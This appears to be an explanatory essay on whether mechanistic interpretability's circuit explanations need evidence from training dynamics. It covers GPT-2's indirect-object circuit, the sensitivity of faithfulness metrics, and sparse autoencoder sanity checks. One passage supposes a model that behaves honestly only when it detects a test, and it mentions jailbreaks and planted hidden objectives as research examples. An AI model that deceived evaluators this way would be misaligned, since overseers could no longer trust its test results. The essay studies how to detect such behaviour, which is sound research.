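# Must interpretability explanations be grounded in training dynamics to be trusted?

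## What is a circuit explanation, and what would it mean to ground it in training?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually take a fully trained network, look for the internal parts responsible for some behaviour, and describe what each part contributes. They call a connected set of such parts a circuit. The study of circuits took shape around 2020 and soon spread to language models, partly because researchers hoped to judge a model's safety from its workings as well as its answers.

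Circuits form during training rather than by design, and researchers disagree about how much that matters for whether to trust a description of one. Some think experiments on the trained network can be enough. Others want the description checked against the training that produced the circuit. The most demanding view is that a description deserves trust only if it follows from a theory of how networks learn.

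### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs.

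Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token's position the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Each layer has two sorts of component: attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

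$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the tokens, and the other terms are the contributions of the heads and the MLP block in layer $k$. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can ask what one head added and what the network would do without it.

At the current position, a head forms a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every position up to that point. The better the match, the more weight a position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average a third vector, called the value, across those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

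Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, and the network makes predictions on a large body of text. A formula called the loss scores the predictions: the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the basic update as

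$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $t$ counts the steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The developer chooses the architecture, the data, the loss and this rule. None of them contains an instruction to build any particular mechanism.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The same training setup with a different seed produces a different network, which may predict text about as well but have its parts arranged differently. Training dynamics means how and why a network's weights, internal structure and behaviour change over a run.

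### Features and circuits

Suppose a small language model, built from familiar kinds of parts, reads "Maria lost her keys, so the neighbours phoned" and gives "Maria" a 60 per cent probability of being the next token. In layer 1, an MLP block adds a certain direction to the residual stream wherever the token is a person's name. In layer 4, a head forms a query at "phoned" that matches any key containing that direction, so it puts about 0.9 of its attention weight on "Maria". The value it collects there encodes which name it is. The head adds this to the residual stream at "phoned", and the network's last step turns it into a high probability for "Maria". Switching the head off lowers that probability to 5 per cent.

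The direction that marks names is a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. Features are hard to define precisely. Olah gives the easy answer as a "meaningful, articulable property of the input" that the network encodes as a direction in its activations, but objects that this excludes any feature humans do not understand. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that the feature must affect what the model does. A direction that activated on every name would fail this condition if no later component used it. They also warn that a direction that meets the condition may be only one of several ways in which the model represents the same thing.

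The block, the head and the route between them make up the circuit. More formally, researchers can represent the network's whole computation as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that they claim carries out a particular computation. A circuit explanation identifies the parts and describes what each one does. Researchers test it partly by its faithfulness, which is how closely the proposed circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Some circuit research looks for the parts behind a capability across a whole dataset of prompts, while other work traces how the model reached one answer to one prompt.

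### What a circuit explanation explains

One can ask at least four questions about the model that writes "Maria". The first is what it does, which is repeat a name from earlier in the sentence. The second is which parts do this, and the answer is the block and the head. The third is how those parts arose. Perhaps the block was marking names by step 2,000 of training, while the head spread its attention evenly until step 6,000 and then sharpened it within a few hundred steps. The fourth is why training favoured them. A plausible answer is that copying names lowers the loss because names recur in ordinary text, though one would want to train a second model on text without recurring names before believing it.

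A circuit explanation describes how a model's parts perform a computation. It could be entirely correct without explaining how those parts arose. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Position*, a paper urging the field to study training dynamics. They separate "what computations does this model perform?" from "why did these computations develop?" and consider it a shortcoming that most interpretability work stops at the first question.

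The ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a similar division in 1963, arguing that a full understanding of an animal's behaviour needs its mechanism, development, function and evolution. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies his list to AI and identifies mechanism as the standard focus of mechanistic interpretability. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) instead uses Aristotle's four causes, which for a network are its architecture, its algorithm, the optimisation process that produced it and its task. Neither list quite fits here. Aristotle's "efficient cause", the process of creation, combines the course training took with the reason it took that course, and a researcher with a full set of checkpoints may know the course in detail without knowing the reason.

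Some definitions of the field don't mention training history. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to concern the model itself (rather than the larger software system around it), refer to real entities in the model, trace causes step by step from input to output, and be open to refutation. An account of the copying head could meet all these conditions without describing how the head formed. It would then count as a mechanistic explanation, but training may still matter to whether anyone should believe it.

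### Three meanings of "grounded in training"

Some explanations include a claim about training history. Calling a head vestigial, unlike saying that it copies names, means that it did something earlier in training and no longer does. Experiments on the finished network can show that the head is idle now, but everyone should agree that the claim about what it once did needs evidence from earlier in training.

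Grounding can also mean deducing a circuit from the architecture, data, loss and update rule. A researcher would calculate from these that training will produce a head that copies names, much as an astronomer calculates an orbit from the law of gravitation. Simon and colleagues want a first-principles theory of learning of this kind, which they call learning mechanics.

In grounding as evidence, the explanation is still about the finished network, but the researcher checks it against the training history. If the head's attention sharpens at the same checkpoint where the model starts repeating names, that is some evidence for the explanation. If the model was already repeating names a thousand steps earlier, some other part must have produced the behaviour then, and may still contribute to it. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish studying training for its own sake from using it as a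 tool for understanding the model.

An explanation can be grounded in one of these senses but not another. A circuit might appear in every seed and at every late checkpoint without any theory explaining why, and a theorist might derive a circuit on paper without examining any checkpoints.

### Three positions on trust

The derivation requirement is the view that a circuit explanation deserves trust only if it follows from a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues share the ambition behind this view, but they propose a partnership with interpretability and do not ask anyone to distrust circuits that lack a derivation. The strong form is still worth stating because people who want to put interpretability on solid foundations can end up assuming it.

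The training-evidence requirement is more moderate. It requires checking a circuit explanation against checkpoints, seeds or training data, but doesn't require a theory to explain the result. Biderman and colleagues lean this way when they object that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Naomi Saphra also leans this way in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She urges other researchers to look beyond the last checkpoint, though she grants that some simple claims don't require studying training.

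On the own-terms view, tests on the finished network can be enough. The view starts from the undisputed fact that a model's weights and input determine everything it computes. Olah calls the parameters "a finite description of a neural network", and a researcher can read every weight, record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. Someone who holds this view may find the history of the copying head fascinating, but thinks that a good enough set of experiments on the head can justify believing in it without that history. The view does not imply that the tests researchers have actually run are good enough.

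### Trust in which claim?

People who trust or doubt a circuit explanation are trusting or doubting a particular claim about a particular range of inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, with the example of refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict when the model will refuse, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the layer produces it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's refusals). A researcher might also claim that the change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, but that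 claim alone implies nothing about other prompts.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns the point into a formula. A score for an explanation is an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, which one can write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; i \sim Q}\,[\,s(x, i)\,]$$

with $P$ for the inputs, $Q$ for the interventions and $s$ for the score on one trial. For the copying head, $P$ might be sentences containing one name, and $Q$ might replace the head's output with its output on some other sentence. Add sentences such as "Maria lent Tomas her keys, so the neighbours phoned", and $P$ has changed. The head may now divide its attention between two names, and the old score tells us little about how the explanation will fare. Precision matters as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote with approval a maxim that one only ever interprets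 a network "at a given scale of precision", and a description good enough for steering a model roughly may be far too coarse for a guarantee about its behaviour.

Published work is often vague about all this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims; many gave a validation score instead. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result doesn't measure the whole field, but two human coders found a similar pattern in a second audit of thirty papers, though some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

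These claims need different evidence from training. Experiments on the finished model can directly test the claim that, in this network and on sentences with one name, the head raises the probability of that name, and it is hard to see what an earlier checkpoint could add. The claim that networks trained by the same recipe contain a similar head is about many networks, so anyone would agree that it needs testing on several seeds. If the developer plans to keep training the model, the claim that the head will keep this function needs new tests later because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another.

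The hard case is a claim such as "this head is how the model keeps track of people", when it is used to predict what the model will do with text unlike anything in the tests. The claim is about one finished network, which seems to favour the own-terms view, but it also covers inputs that nobody has tried. A defender of that view would ask for more varied experiments on the same weights. A defender of the training-evidence requirement would reply that such experiments can lead researchers to mistake a by-product of training for a working part, and that comparing checkpoints and seeds helps to tell the two apart.

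## How is a circuit explanation tested on the finished model alone?

Researchers can set any activation in a neural network to any value and rerun the prompt as often as their computing budget allows. The best argument for the own-terms view starts from this ability. The weights determine what a network does with any input, so an explanation that is wrong about how the network computes should fail some experiment on them. An earlier checkpoint has different weights, and what is true of it may not be true of the model people use. But nobody can run every experiment, and researchers have more than once relied on tests that proved less than they seemed to.

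### A circuit in GPT-2

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how it finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of over 100,000 such sentences. The paper's measure of this preference is the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores the model computes for the two names just before it turns scores into probabilities. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

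Researchers can find out which of the model's 144 attention heads matter by ablating them, which means replacing their outputs. Zeros are the simplest replacement, but later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual output as a kind of constant, so zeros can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is.

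Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on a different input. For example, one could run the model on the Mary sentence while giving a single head the output it had on a sentence about three other people. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the head was carrying information the preference depended on. Researchers also run the altered sentence and restore an activation from the original to see whether the preference returns. Path patching sends the head's changed output only to certain components, while the rest of the network receives the original output. This separates a head that writes the answer directly from one that works through other heads.

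Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They found three heads in late layers that had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. These heads, which they called name movers, attended mostly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever they attended to. When the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries revealed four heads that steer attention away from "John", and patching the paths into those four revealed heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. On this account, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Each head matters only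 at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes 1.1 per cent of all the combinations of head and position.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The faithfulness test measures the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F(M)$ is the whole model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ is the average when researchers knock out every head outside a circuit $C$. For the indirect-object circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the whole model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's performance. This result also depended on the MLP blocks, all of which Wang and colleagues left running. Without any MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could not do the task at all.

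A high score can hide a missing part. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same circuit, and either is enough by itself. A researcher who finds one copy will get a perfect faithfulness score and never suspect the other. Completeness is meant to catch this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For every set of heads $K$ within $C$, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

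should be small. There are far too many sets to try, so Wang and colleagues tried random ones, then whole groups of heads, then a greedy search that removed heads one at a time so as to make the gap as large as possible. The random sets and the groups revealed little. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name, and the sets responsible mostly mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not interpret.

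Minimality guards against padding. For each part $v$ of the circuit there should be some set $K$ such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a real difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head passed, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A cut-down circuit that left out two groups of heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but it failed the completeness test much more easily. One of the missing groups was a set of eight backup heads. Wang and colleagues had found them by knocking out all the name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backups took over. The researchers guessed that this resulted from dropout, a training technique that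 switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. Checking that guess would take training experiments, whereas the backups were found with just another round of knockouts on the finished model.

The explanation also made a prediction about new text. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, it should make more mistakes on a passage that repeats both names. When an extra sentence about Mary was added in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The own-terms view can support claims about untried inputs only with results like this. The success is modest, though, because Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that some heads behaved on these passages in ways their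 account did not cover.

### What the score depends on

The 87 per cent depends on decisions that could reasonably have been different. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit while varying them. Researchers must decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and what to replace the ablated activation with. They must also decide which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of seven earlier studies had made all the same choices.

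Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did. The score tended to fall when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name higher.

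A circuit's score even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, which produced the lower figure. Scores on individual sentences varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it badly on many sentences.

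An experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that checkpoints would not have helped. They used tiny transformers that a program called Tracr builds directly from written code, so the models have no training history and researchers believe they know the correct circuit in advance. One of these models calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. It has a connection that carries only information about position, which does not vary from one input to another. The connection looks irrelevant when researchers patch in an activation from another input, because nothing changes, but essential when they set it to zero, because that destroys the positional information. Earlier researchers had marked down three circuit-finding algorithms for missing connections like this. When Miller and colleagues judged the algorithms against the circuit that fits the kind of ablation the algorithms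 use, all three (two of them after some adaptation) recovered it perfectly.

The two ablations test different things. In the GPT-2 example, ablating with zeros also tests the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while ablating with averages over sentences with other names isolates how it selects the name. A researcher has to state which of these she meant to study, since training records can't settle that, and report the spread of results across sentences along with the average.

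### From correlation to cause

Even a well-specified ablation supports only some conclusions. Joshi and colleagues classify these conclusions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which evidence from one rung cannot establish a claim on a higher one. They illustrate each rung with a claim about refusal. Let $h$ be the activations in some layer and $y$ whether the model refuses.

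The lowest rung is association, $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where knowing the activations helps to predict refusal. An earlier layer could still be driving both the activations and the refusal. The middle rung is intervention, where a researcher sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that the activations affect refusal on the tested prompts, but the model may have other routes to refusal. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns whether a model that complied with a particular harmful prompt $x_0$ would have refused it if the activations had been $\tilde{h}$.

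In medicine the top rung is very hard to reach, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A researcher can rerun a neural network on $x_0$ with the replacement, which is an advantage for the own-terms view, but she still has to decide what else to hold fixed. For example, whether GPT-2 needed its name-mover heads to answer "Mary" depends on how the backup heads are treated. Interfering with one name mover causes a large drop in performance if the backups are held at their ordinary outputs, but removing all the name movers has little effect if the backups are free to respond. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a claim of necessity only makes sense alongside a model of what stays fixed. They add that showing one set of parts to be sufficient doesn't rule out that another set would also be sufficient.

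They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, comparing each claim's wording with the method behind it. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, often because the paper described an intervention with terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit". They call this a pilot study and acknowledge that verbs like "encodes" may just be conventional in the field.

Comparing checkpoints does not by itself show that a head causes a behaviour. If the two appear at the same training step, they are associated, but something else that changed at that step could explain both.

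### Many explanations for one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuit explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

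They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each group by swapping its activations between two inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that match the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms scored 100 per cent, in a combined 159 different ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

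Méloux and colleagues varied training by stopping it at different values of the loss, changing the data and adding noise. Noise reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of labellings, and they judged that such changes were unlikely to remove the problem. They did not follow a single network through training. If only one of the 85 circuits had worked at an early checkpoint, that would be some reason to favour it. But one would also have to assume that the network went on using that circuit, and checking this means testing the final weights.

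Stricter tests on the finished network look more promising. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers when run alone, even if the whole network didn't use it. Many of the 85 perfect circuits would presumably have failed the completeness test from the GPT-2 study. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar requirement, that researchers justify every part they leave out. They do not think that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. They also suggest that requiring a single explanation may be too strict, since physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions.

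A deeper weakness of the swapping test is that the mapping it relies on can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The test belongs to an approach called causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if some mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's makes interventions on one match interventions on the other. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as a rotation of the activations, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. One assumption is that a layer's activations still distinguish every input. A powerful enough mapping can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, and translate the result back into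 activations that lead to the right output.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task but still reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy with flexible mappings. They also followed models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, and found that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on. Training history is therefore relevant here, and a researcher might take this trend as a sign that the network was acquiring the algorithm. But the untrained network was enough to expose the false positive, and the fix is to restrict the mapping. How tightly to restrict it is an open problem. Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss, and they see no principled way to balance a mapping's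 complexity against its accuracy.

### Features in random networks

Many recent circuits have features as their nodes, where the GPT-2 circuit had heads. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from a large dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_j$:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Sparse means that nearly all the coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any given input. A language model then reads the passages on which a direction is active and writes a description. The description scores well if a model can use it to predict where the direction is active in other text.

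In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, the random network's features scored about as well as the trained network's, even though a random network has learned nothing. A control that gave each token a fresh random encoding every time it occurred scored close to chance. The reason may be that even a random network preserves information about which word it was given, and a feature that responds to the word "trainers" is easy to find and describe.

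Another measurement did distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as it would if features became more abstract there, while in random models it tended to stay low. They add that sparse autoencoders may still capture something real in trained models, but that a high average score isn't evidence of it.

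In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze some of its parts at random values, or kept its directions close to random starting points, and compared it with an ordinary autoencoder on activations from two open models. The randomised versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary one, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour through the autoencoder's features. Editing is an intervention, so moving from the lowest to the middle rung of the causal ladder did not expose the fault. "Close" is a loose description, since the directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees. But Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two set-ups, four designs each accounted for 71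 per cent of the variance in the data. Three of them had found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best had found 43 per cent.

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows whether a method responds to anything that training put into the network. This comparison needs no record of training, even though a random network resembles the checkpoint from step zero. Heap and colleagues included the actual step-zero weights, but they got the same result from random weights drawn with the mean and variance of the trained ones, which anyone with the finished model can generate.

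### Proving a bound

Except on the smallest networks, all these tests cover only a sample of inputs and interventions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proposed using an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model over every input in a stated range. Such a proof always exists, because one can run the model on each input and count the correct answers. For a model that outputs the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes $64^4$ runs, about 16.8 million.

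Now suppose the explanation is that a head attends most to the largest number and copies it. A verifier can check the attention by going through the 4,096 pairs of numbers, and the copying by going through single numbers. For everything the explanation leaves out, the verifier assumes the worst case. If the explanation is good, these assumptions make little difference, and a short proof gives a bound close to the model's true accuracy. If it is poor, either the bound is weak or the proof becomes longer, approaching the length of a check of every input.

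Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained for this task from 151 seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The method helps with the problem of unrestricted mappings, because a complicated mapping would take a long proof to check and so its complexity would count against it. It doesn't use checkpoints. It is hard to scale, because small errors without any pattern add up from one step of the computation to the next, and allowing for them can leave the bound too loose to be useful. Later proofs for networks that learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, also concern very small models.

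### How much should an explanation have to do?

Barez and colleagues respond to the unreliability of single scores by asking for five kinds of evidence.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions | Compare the scores with measured effects over many prompts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | Count the prompts on which ablating the parts has a clear effect |
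| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that should not matter | Repeat the analysis with new seeds, reworded prompts or other checkpoints |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Ablate the parts, then everything else, then look at other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | See if it helps them to predict what the model will do |

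They want comparisons with random sets of parts of the same size, and reports of all five results, including the bad ones. Their measure of necessity is the fraction of performance lost when the parts are gone:

$$1 - \frac{\text{performance with the parts ablated}}{\text{normal performance}}$$

By this formula, GPT-2's name movers score only about 0.05 because backup heads compensate for them, even though the name movers contribute most of the answer when the model runs without intervention. Barez and colleagues don't treat their metrics as the only correct ones, and they concede that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary and that running all the tests takes a lot of resources.

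Stability is the framework's only criterion that involves evidence from beyond the finished model, and it does so only to a limited extent. The seeds in its formula are those of the interpretability method. For example, a researcher might train two sparse autoencoders on the same network and compare their features. Agreement between them would not show that a second network, trained from a different seed, has the same circuit. The framework includes comparing checkpoints of the model itself, but only as one of several possible checks. It is therefore compatible with the own-terms view for claims about a single model, but does not meet the training-evidence requirement.

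Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, argued in 2025 for a more practical standard. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would be progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by the results. By this standard, a detector that catches more harmful requests than its rivals is better even if no one can say how the model represents harm. The standard suits the trouble with sparse autoencoders, since reconstructing activations or finding features that merely look meaningful doesn't count as success. A pragmatist would use training checkpoints only if they improved the results.

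The ambitious camp, which still wants complete explanations of how models work, can answer that task scores are weakest as evidence in the cases that matter most for safety. For example, an honest model and a model that behaves honestly only when it detects a test would both pass every test that the second can recognise. The results could not distinguish the two models, but a full account of the mechanism would. Joshi and colleagues raise a related objection from causal inference. They argue that success on a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. They cite detectors built on sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed.

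The objection is sound, but the ambitious camp has no complete explanation of a large model to use instead of task scores. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and a rare dishonest response could easily fall in the unexplained part. Pragmatists can also turn some of the hard cases into tasks. For example, researchers have planted a hidden objective in a model and challenged others to find it.

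## Why do some researchers say the training history is needed?

Most of the tests described so far start from a trained network. Naomi Saphra thinks researchers who rely on them risk explaining a model from its final state as if it had no past, a mistake people made about animals before Darwin. In her 2023 essay in The Gradient, she calls this "interpretability creationism". For centuries, she writes, Europeans believed that a nesting bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. The bird did feed the chick, but it was hard to see that the cuckoo had tricked it without asking how the cuckoo's habits evolved.

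### Saphra's argument

One premise is that training leaves structures in a network that have no function. Such a structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never did anything, which is how Saphra thinks of junk DNA. She expects these structures because networks work differently at different stages of training. Early on, language models behave much like tables of short word sequences, and they learn more complex linguistic patterns later. Structures that served the early approach may remain after the model stops using it, and a researcher who finds one may mistake it for a working part.

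Saphra's other premise is that switching a structure off, the obvious way to check whether it matters, can mislead researchers. The intervention puts the network into a state it may never have been in before, and networks can behave erratically in unfamiliar states. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she imagines a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may have nothing to do with French in particular, but interact strongly with the rest of the model. Removing a vestigial part could be especially misleading. If other parts of the network have learned to cancel its output, removing it leaves their signal with nothing to cancel, and performance falls even though the part was contributing nothing.

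Saphra concludes that without knowing a system's history, "it is difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". She qualifies this with two concessions. First, some claims need no evidence from training, such as the claim that a neuron activates when the input has a certain property. She compares these to what ancient people knew about organs: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke about an old theory that the brain cools the blood, and it shows that a seemingly obvious purpose can be wrong. Second, she grants that watching a network train is not enough to establish a cause. Interpretability researchers also have to intervene, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics.

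Saphra proposes only that researchers repeat their analysis of the final model on several earlier checkpoints. She describes doing this after she and her co-authors had trained text classifiers from many seeds and found that they fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that runs had become trapped in different regions of possible weights, but one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some other models did cross over. This is a good use of checkpoints, but the claim was about the course of training, so a defender of the own-terms view would also have wanted them.

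### How often do interventions mislead?

The premise about interventions has since received some support. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching can easily produce unnatural activations. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. If we take the point at the right-hand edge and replace its vertical coordinate with that of the point at the top, the result lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. With almost any shape, patching enough pairs will produce a point outside it. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

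Displacing an activation often does no harm, because the change doesn't affect later layers. In other cases it could trigger a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, and the researcher would see the expected answer even though the wrong mechanism produced it. Grant and colleagues built artificial examples of this, but they stress that displacement alone doesn't make a published finding wrong.

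Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) looked for the problem in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They planted hidden pathways that stayed silent on every test prompt, so they would know which interventions depended on them. One common method searches for a direction in the activations that gives the expected answers when its value is swapped between inputs. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of this method's successes relied mainly on a planted pathway, at least for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones barely helped to identify these false successes.

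A better test was to hold later neurons within the range they have when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measure how much of the decision survives. When Liu and Chen applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models with nothing planted in them, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions showed signs of an unnatural pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30 per cent in one setting, where the search excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The test can miss pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range, so the true figures may be higher.

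Saphra is right that an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, but this seems to be rare in the two older model families. Liu and Chen didn't need training history to look for such cases. Checkpoints would not have removed the difficulty, because switching off a head at step 50,000 puts the network into an unfamiliar state, just as it does at the end of training. Changing the training itself is different because the network learns with the change in place and can adapt to it.

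### A grid of evidence

In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra sorts evidence into three kinds. Observational evidence shows that a model has both a structure and an ability. Correlational evidence shows that the two vary together across many models, and causal evidence shows that changing the structure changes the ability. Each kind can come from studying finished models or from following a model through training, which gives six combinations.

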